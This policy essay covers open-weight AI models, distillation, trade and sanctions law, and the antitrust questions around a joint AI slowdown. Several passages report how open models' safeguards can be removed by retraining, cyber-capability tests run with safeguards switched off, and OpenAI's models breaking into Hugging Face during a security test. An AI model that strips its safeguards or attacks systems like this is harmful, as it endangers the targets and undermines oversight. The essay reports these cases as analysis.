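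The government has since taken several narrower steps. The Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's technology, and three security agencies published an advisory on distillation in September. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' large-scale use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. None of these steps stops an American company from downloading K3.

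### Why published weights are harder to control

A company that sells access to a closed model can filter requests, watch for suspicious accounts, ban customers and fix faults after release. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of this. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train it again to comply. Uren cites research from May 2026 that found this retraining quick and easy. In its assessment of Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, wrote that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever prompts.

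Nobody can recall published weights. If testers discover in September that a model published in July can help to make a biological weapon, the developer can take down only its own copy. The signatories of the open letter accept this, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in a model they can inspect. Like Narayanan and Kapoor in 2023, they also warn against relying on a few models.

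The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, supports the argument about defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models attacked the platform during a security test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, since a record of an attack looks much like an attempt to carry one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Closed developers could reduce this problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI do through programmes for leading security firms, but such programmes help only the firms that the developer chooses.

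Amodei doubts that access generally favours defenders, and he thinks biology is the clearest case where it doesn't. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, whereas protecting a population takes years even in the best case. This seems right about biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, but there is no similarly quick fix for a new disease. The argument for openness is therefore stronger for computer security than for biology, and a rule that treated the two alike would probably be too strict for computer security or too lax for biology.

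### What K3 added to the risk

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after K3's release. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results overstate what the model could do to a well-protected company.

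K3's release gave attackers a clearly more capable model than GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. Four closed models on public sale had also completed the same simulated attack, but the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Customers get those models with the safeguards on. A criminal might reasonably prefer a weaker model that always complies to a stronger one that refuses and gets the account reported. Comparing raw ability alone therefore understates how useful K3 was to attackers.

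Lambert, whose newsletter covers open models, thinks even publishing the weights of Claude Mythos would have done little harm in July, though he expects this to change as models improve. He wants the best closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones so that people have time to prepare. According to Uren, UK AISI estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months for open models released in April. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in closed models in January will be available to anyone by August, unless open developers hold back.

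A rule meant to prevent misuse could limit either the publishing of weights or the use of Chinese models. A limit on publishing would keep a dangerous American model from spreading, but it would burden American developers of open models. A limit on use would not stop an attacker, who can download the same file and ignore the rule. Amodei made this point against a ban, observing that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". The limit on use could still address other dangers, such as a hidden fault in a model that a hospital relies on, but as a defence against misuse it protects sellers far more than the public.

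### Distillation and its share of the credit

Training models on the answers of stronger ones, known as distillation, has become mainstream in Chinese industry, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes a lot of computing. The practice is legal, and developers elsewhere use it too.

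American companies restrict distillation by contract. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission. These clauses are a private entry barrier for American start-ups as much as for Alibaba, and they resemble Westlaw's refusal to license its headnotes to Ross. They are also hard to reconcile with the developers' argument that AI may learn from other people's writing without payment. The developers can reply that their customers agreed to the terms, while a person who posts a review online has made no contract with anyone who reads it. This is a fair legal distinction, but start-ups still can't learn from the best models on the market.

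Anthropic alleges that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer might reach within weeks, so counting messages would not distinguish the fraudulent accounts from legitimate ones.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The advisory lists the American models each company allegedly targeted and describes how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these firms build their models, and said the campaigns ran "likely with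 Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

The agencies accept that distillation is a valid training method, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. Their advice to American companies includes subtly altering the answers they give suspected distillers. A customer suspected by mistake, perhaps a small American competitor testing the product, would then get worse answers without knowing it. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told senators in April that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Secretly degrading answers makes it hard for outsiders to check that balance.

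Sources differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms and data. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal.

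The evidence suggests that distillation played a modest role in K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Ball agreed, although his employer would gain from the opposite conclusion. The dates also weaken the allegation about Fable 5. The government's own directive had taken Fable 5 off the market from 12 to 30 June, and K3 came out on 16 July. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 had probably contributed nothing. Moonshot may still have distilled older models, and the advisory alleges that it had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT since mid-2025.

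Z.AI may depend more on distillation. It missed a planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times. In the spring, Kratsios had argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that developers who rely on distillation may not keep their gains once detection improves. If he is right, the closed laboratories can protect much of their lead themselves, and the case for restricting the finished models is weaker.

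Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models. Those developers would lose the models they build on if the penalty for distillation were a ban on the distilled model.

### Theft and dumping

American trade law offers ways to complain about a foreign model without mentioning safety, but they fit poorly. Just Security recommends the International Trade Commission, which can exclude imports that infringe patents or copyrights or that rely on stolen trade secrets. The accuser would have to present evidence and the accused could answer it, which is much better than a warning with no findings. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods and not digital files sent over the internet.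 Congress would probably have to change the law before the commission could exclude a download.

The accuser would also need to own something the law protects. American copyright generally requires a human author, so a chatbot's answers may belong to no one. Breaking a company's terms of use is a matter of contract. A trade secret claim looks more promising where a distiller used deception to extract reasoning the company had hidden.

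Dumping means selling abroad for less than at home, or below cost, in a way that injures the importing country's industry. K3's weights are free in China too, so comparing the export price with the home price would not show dumping. Officials could compare the price with the cost of developing the model, but the usual remedy is a duty calculated as a percentage of the import's value, so the duty on free weights would be zero. Stout adds that a company selling below cost to destroy its rivals normally plans to raise prices later. A developer that has given its weights away has no obvious way to do that. Dumping cases don't require evidence that the seller could recoup its losses, which is a test from competition law, but he is right that a predatory plan is hard to believe without a way to recoup them.

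Sanctions have gaps as well. Putting Moonshot on the Commerce Department's Entity List would require American firms to get licences before supplying it with controlled technology, but would not stop an American from downloading K3. An emergency order against the file would conflict with a statutory exception for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout concludes that the company selling access is best placed to stop distillation, because it sees the accounts, payments and patterns of questions. He adds that a ban would shield careless companies from the consequences of their weak security.

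### From a ban to equal tests

The measures that officials and companies have discussed restrict open models to very different degrees.

| Measure | What it restricts | Likely safety benefit | Likely gain for sellers of closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on American use of Chinese open models | Every lawful American user | Little against misuse, some against hidden faults | Large |
| Procurement rule, such as the DeepSeek order | Government agencies and their suppliers | Protects government systems and data | Moderate, larger if private firms follow |
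| Official warnings without findings | Nothing formally | Impossible to check | Moderate, mostly among banks and other regulated customers |
| Same capability tests for open and closed models | Models that fail | Potentially large | Depends on the pass mark |

The order to remove DeepSeek from US federal systems also covers technology that others have developed using DeepSeek's models, according to Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026). A government may choose its suppliers, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order does not affect private computers or personal use. But an American start-up that adapted a DeepSeek model would have to rebuild its product before selling it to an agency, while a company that sells its own closed model would not have to change anything.

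*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that officials cited servers in China and the risk that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. Those are good reasons to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's own app, but they don't apply to a copy of the model running on an American agency's computers, which need not send anything to China. DHS could have other evidence about the weights, but Slashdot, relaying the BBC, says the department did not specify the threats.

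The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) cites experts who said the order may also influence private software firms and cloud providers. Ball had predicted something close to this in July. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, although DHS made it public only on 19 October. The timing does not show that anyone acted on Ball's post, since officials had discussed similar measures in 2025.

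Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) concludes that some American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic compete but do very little to govern what AI can do. The best answer to that criticism is to test every capable model for the same dangers. Just Security and Amodei both support such testing, although they disagree about almost everything else. The K3 assessment was quick, which suggests that testing need not take long. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

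Applying the same tests to open and closed models would still burden open models more. Testers can reasonably examine a closed model as customers receive it, with its filters on. They would have to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, because anyone can. An open model could therefore fail at a level of ability at which a closed one passes. This difference would protect companies that sell closed models, but it would be justified if testers could show that the model was dangerous without its safeguards. It would be hard to defend if officials assumed the danger without evidence, or applied the stricter assumption only to models from China.

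An American test, like an approval licence, would not bind Moonshot in China. The US government could bar American hosting companies from offering a model that failed. This would limit the model's ordinary commercial use, but copies would remain available abroad. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and that the Chinese government would have to take part.

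## Agreements to slow development and the antitrust exemption

A safety test can stop one dangerous model, but it doesn't slow the companies racing to build the next one. In 2026 several leading American developers said they wanted to slow down together. Some also asked for an antitrust exemption, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce.

### Why a joint slowdown resembles a cartel

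A cartel is a group of competitors that agree not to compete in some respect, usually by charging more or selling less. A pact to develop AI models more slowly looks similar to outsiders. Customers get weaker models than they would otherwise have had, and each company can spend less on computing without worrying that a rival will overtake it. The small number of companies adds to the suspicion. Salib (2026), who disputes that AI is a natural monopoly, still counts only three firms at the frontier, "maybe three and a half". Three firms can reach an agreement much more easily than thirty, and their customers have few alternatives.

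The companies answer that none of them can slow down alone. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, share a market worth $20 billion. If they develop at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If only one slows down, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $16 billion. Suppose also that each laboratory going at full speed creates a risk of accidents that costs A and B an average of $4 billion each. The table gives A's profit and then B's, in billions of dollars.

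| | B slows down | B goes at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A goes at full speed | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

A earns $2 billion more by running at full speed than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and earn $2 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI labs in July.

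Members of a price-fixing ring face the same dilemma. Each earns more by undercutting the others, but all of them earn more if nobody does than if everyone does. The table looks the same for a safety pact and a cartel because it leaves out customers and bystanders. If a slowdown costs customers $6 billion in worse products and prevents $20 billion in expected damage to the public, the pact is worth having. If it prevents no damage, the pact is an ordinary cartel. Much of the disagreement about the companies' motives is about how much damage a slowdown would prevent.

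The claim that no company can slow down alone is also a little too strong. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently pause for a few weeks. A year's slowdown would set a company back much further, and there is no example of one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every laboratory to stop large training runs for six months, and none did.

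### From the staff statement to the lawsuit

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some of their employers supported it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

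In the same month, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a narrower bill that would exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. They had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, according to a September report, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

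In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) moved the argument from sharing information to limiting speed. He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He said pacing did not mean stopping, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it to improve the alignment of their models.

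Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. On 16 September, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been in contact for several weeks, citing OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane.

Two days later, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the public replies of 12 September formed an illegal agreement. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs object to the companies proceeding without regulation or an exemption, but not to their lobbying for either.

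The Trump administration rejected the request. The president called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", and Law360 reports that his administration described the companies' bid as "moat-digging". Law360 calls the exemption they wanted "broad", whereas Amodei had asked in his essay for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The descriptions may refer to different requests, since the companies approached both Congress and the regulators.

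By mid-November, antitrust specialists were still discussing an exemption as something Congress might enact. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so that route may reopen or close within weeks. The lawsuit is probably at an early stage, because defendants in such cases normally spend the first months seeking dismissal. Amodei has meanwhile turned to legislation. His November essay proposes a federal law with five elements, including rules on the pace of frontier development and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating the development of its successors.

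### Sharing warnings and agreeing on speed

An antitrust exemption that let developers share warnings would affect competition very differently from one that let them agree on how fast to develop AI. People on both sides often write about "the antitrust exemption" as if there were only one.

Suppose OpenAI finds a trick that makes a model help with a cyberattack, and tells Anthropic about it. Both companies fix the fault and go on competing. Customers lose nothing and may get safer products. If the companies instead agree that neither will release a stronger model before March, customers have to wait until then to use one.

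In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress let companies exchange details of cyber threats and defences without breaking antitrust law. The exemption does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of information about "future competitive planning", which would include release schedules. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, recommends an explicit exemption on this model for the risks of frontier AI.

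Joint research has a weaker form of protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a research venture's benefits against its harms, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that Congress could extend the Act to such agreements if they are triggered by a specific danger, limited in time and subject to review.

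As Mills describes it, the Banks and Schiff bill is similar to the 2015 Act. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a proposed bill because they thought antitrust law should not deter legitimate work on security risks. Such a bill would leave companies as free to race as before, so it can't do much to protect incumbents. But it could give larger companies an advantage if they shared warnings only among themselves. A start-up that learns of a dangerous fault three months after OpenAI and Google has to spend money finding it again or sell a less secure product. Legislators could prevent that by protecting only exchanges that any qualified developer may join.

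### What antitrust law forbids and permits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", and courts condemn them without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) identifies the risk that a judge would treat a joint pause as a limit on output.

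The antitrust risk depends on how a pause is arranged. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a safety test stops work on it and notifies the others, who pause similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and high if the companies sign a pact. A third option, with risk between the two, is for each company to contract separately with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. This is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

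Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as binding promises and verification, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Cartels need verification too, because, as Stigler argued, price-fixing rings break down when members can secretly cheat. Evaluators with employee-like access to every laboratory would make cheating hard, which would help a cartel as much as a safety pact.

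A company can't defend the pact just by arguing that it makes people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

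The decision leaves some room for arguments about safety. Companies could argue that a shared test benefits competition by making customers trust AI and buy more of it. It is much harder to argue this for a limit on the speed of development. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls on people who are not customers, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to take that chance. If an agreement made ten million subscriptions at $240 a year worth 5% less, the loss would be $120 million a year, and a court would triple that amount in damages.

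The subscribers' suit may not get that far, because courts require more than evidence that competitors acted alike at about the same time. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint rests on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's that he would not wait for one. Altman's remark helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that he meant to act, but he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety and did not promise to delay any release. Amodei had written that the industry-wide step would need government support, which implies that nobody had yet agreed to it. The weeks of contact that Lehane described could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed.

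An exemption from the administration would not have prevented the suit. The Justice Department can promise not to prosecute, but only Congress can stop private plaintiffs and state attorneys general from suing. The state legislators who asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework in September did not protect them either, because a state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law only if it has a clear policy of displacing competition and actively supervises that conduct.

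Companies may ask for such a policy together, though. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers complained that railways had jointly run a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government, even when the aim is to harm a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lobby together for a compulsory slowdown, however much they would gain from it, but they can't agree between themselves to slow down while they wait for the government to decide.

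### The smog-control case

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association over a cooperative programme on exhaust pollution. The companies had begun joint research in the 1950s and shared their patents free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none of them would gain an advantage by fitting pollution controls before the others.

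A device that recycled fumes leaking from the engine's crankcase could have gone into cars nationwide for the 1962 model year, but the government said the carmakers agreed to wait until 1963, although some had been willing to install it sooner. It also said they agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, and the carmakers then found that they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case in October 1969 without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

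The case is a warning about joint safety work because each carmaker had reason to fear that a rival would offer a cleaner car, and the agreement removed that fear. AI companies also compete on safety to some extent. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which other companies copy good practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. If the labs did all their alignment research jointly, each would have less to lose by being slow.

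The comparison with a pacing agreement is weaker. The carmakers held back the safety device and kept selling the polluting product, whereas AI companies would hold back the hazardous product and, if they kept their word, spend the time on safety. A pact that limits how far any member may go beyond the common standard is much closer to the smog case. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.

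Antitrust law can also discourage companies from doing more for safety. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government planned to require. It closed the inquiry in early 2020 without taking action. The Trump administration opposed California's limits, and critics saw the investigation as political. An AI company whose agreement displeased the administration might face a similar investigation.

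### Who gains from a slowdown

Amodei says the leading laboratories would lose under the plan. In his August post, he wrote that Anthropic's preferred version would slow only the strongest models, "while not constraining those who are catching up". Critics say he wants to preserve his own lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and argues that all of his proposals benefit the company. Bolt (2026), writing from the right in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, makes a similar complaint about regulation.

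Whether Amodei or his critics are right depends on the rule. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability, the follower's scores 88, and each company improves by 4 points a month. The follower is 12 points, or three months, behind. The table shows where the two companies would be after six months.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Follower's delay behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
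| No agreement | 124 | 112 | 3 months |
| Everyone improves at half speed | 112 | 100 | 6 months |
| Everyone stops | 100 | 88 | Fixed until the pause ends |
| Only the best model slows to half speed | 112 | 112 | None |

Amodei is right about the last rule, because the follower catches up in six months and the leader can no longer charge extra for a better model. The critics are right about the two middle rules. If everyone slows to half speed, the gap in ability stays the same but the follower takes twice as long to close it. If everyone stops, the developers' ranking stays the same, and the leader could keep selling its better model throughout the pause.

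Even the rule that Amodei prefers protects the leader from a rival with better ideas. Suppose the follower improves by 6 points a month. Without an agreement, it would catch up after six months and be 12 points ahead after a year. With a limit on the best model, it would catch up after only three months, but the limit would then apply to it too, because it would be at the frontier. It couldn't pull ahead, and the chance of pulling ahead is what attracts investors to a company that is behind. Legislators could avoid this by letting a newcomer exceed the limit by a fixed amount, but they would have to accept some of the risk that the limit is meant to reduce.

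The feature that makes Amodei's version fair to followers also limits how much safety it provides. If the follower is a foreign company outside the agreement, it keeps improving by 4 points a month after it has caught up. It reaches 124 points after nine months, only three months later than the leader would have without a pact. Slowing the leaders can delay a given ability by no more than their lead over the fastest company that doesn't take part. Lambert, writing about Kimi K3 in July, put the lead over Chinese and open models at three to five months. An American pact is therefore unlikely to give Amodei his extra year or two, unless chip controls widen the lead or the Chinese companies depend so much on copying American models that they slow down as well. Anthropic concedes part of this in a warning, quoted by Felstead, that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors catch up".

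Embedded evaluators would add another fixed cost, which the largest companies could most easily afford, but Karpf worries more that the evaluators won't restrain anyone. He notes that the government places supervisors inside banks and can impose heavy fines. An AI company could withdraw its evaluators' access, and the evaluators may hope for much better paid jobs there, so they are in a weaker position than bank supervisors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Amodei had proposed that governments require the evaluators at other companies, which would answer part of this objection, but Anthropic's own commitment is voluntary. If the monitoring is as weak as Karpf expects, a pact would do little to improve safety or sustain a cartel, and the companies would gain mostly good publicity.

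### Alternatives to a private pact

Most specialists who have considered an antitrust exemption prefer something more limited. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether companies that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. Nearly all opposed a new statute, and the most common answer was that agency guidance would be enough. One pointed to a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber represents businesses and doesn't name the experts beside their answers, so the survey is a rough guide to opinion, but Felstead also opposes any general exemption.

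The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened an inquiry into replacing them. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review letter" stating whether the department would sue. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Published guidelines are better for small companies than letters, because anyone can rely on them without hiring a lawyer to negotiate. Neither guidelines nor letters bind a court, and guidance could not easily approve a limit on the pace of development that the Sherman Act forbids. Guidance is therefore better suited to encouraging shared testing and warnings than to slowing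 development.

A standards body could write common safety tests, and on 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Industries do abuse such bodies. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used American electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that publishes the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the plastic product lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that this did not count as petitioning the government, even though many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law. The steel makers' stated worry about fire and toxic fumes may have been partly sincere, but they won the vote by paying for members. An AI standards body would need rules against that, and seats for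 companies trying to catch up.

The government can also supervise a private agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives companies that join an officially sponsored "voluntary agreement" a defence against antitrust suits. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The procedure would suit a short pause after a dangerous discovery better than a lasting limit on speed. It also depends on an administration that wants to use it, and the current one does not.

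Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes frontier developers stop when their models cross defined danger thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit and pacing among the five principles of the law Amodei now proposes, alongside testing and auditing. Such a law could still favour incumbents, for the same reasons as approval licences, and the leading companies would lobby over every threshold. But legislators would have to debate the limit in public, companies that are behind could argue for a version that lets them catch up, and a court could review how officials applied it. In a private pact, the leading companies would settle all of this among themselves. Hanley and Rao consider the exemption request a ruse, but they propose a structure for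 holding safety talks until the federal government is ready to lead them.

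## Who lobbied for and against the rules

The *Noerr* decision lets companies lobby together for a law that would hurt their rivals, so an AI company that wanted such a law could ask for it openly. Letters to legislators, spending reports and election filings show whether any did, but they more often record what a company asked for than why.

### What each company asked for

The table shows the main positions of seven companies. The last column covers federal pre-emption, meaning a national law that overrides state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the best-known attempt, a ten-year moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025. The EU column includes the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

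| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked California to accept federal or EU commitments instead; accepted the law once passed | Welcomed the signed version | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported | Worried about small firms in June 2025; welcomed the signed version | Signed the code | Opposed the moratorium; wants a federal standard |
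| Google | Objected and proposed changes | No prominent position | No prominent position | Asked to exempt open-source software; signed the code with reservations | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed | Called the signed law a positive step | Belongs to a group that advertised against it | Refused to sign the code | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
| Microsoft | Proposed changes | No prominent position | No prominent position | Lobbied to shift duties to companies that use models; signed the code | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium |
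| Nvidia | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | No prominent position | Chief executive called for one federal rule |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, and campaigned for a veto | Opposed | Opposed | Critical; invested in Mistral, which lobbied to weaken it | Campaigned for it |

Of the seven, only Anthropic came close to supporting SB 1047, and it first asked for a weaker bill. In July 2024 it asked legislators to drop a planned new agency and the penalties the state could impose before any harm occurred. Legislators made many of the changes, and in August Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The changes loosened the bill for every developer it covered, including Anthropic's rivals, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden them. Elon Musk also backed the bill, although his company xAI was training large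 models.

The bill's origins count against the process claim. Senator Scott Wiener wrote it with the backing of three advocacy groups, one of them linked to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Critics did point out that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, might profit from the bill, because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and might have sold the required audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

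A company that took no prominent position may have left the lobbying to others. TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Microsoft, opposed SB 53. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and that larger members may have more say in what the associations do.

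Anthropic sought relief for smaller developers in SB 53. In June 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark also complained that the RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that it did not apply to them. OpenAI's request on SB 53 was more self-serving. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI had done both, while a newcomer would have had to negotiate an agreement first.

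Requests to exempt open models are harder to classify. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, report that Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, wanted open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. Such an exemption would have eased the rules for both Meta, one of the largest companies in the world, and any start-up that published its own model.

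### Public statements and private lobbying

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. The following month *Time* published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties. The two positions are compatible, since Altman wanted licences only for models more capable than GPT-3, but senators heard only the first. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, reports that firms that seemed to support regulation in 2023 then fought SB 1047.

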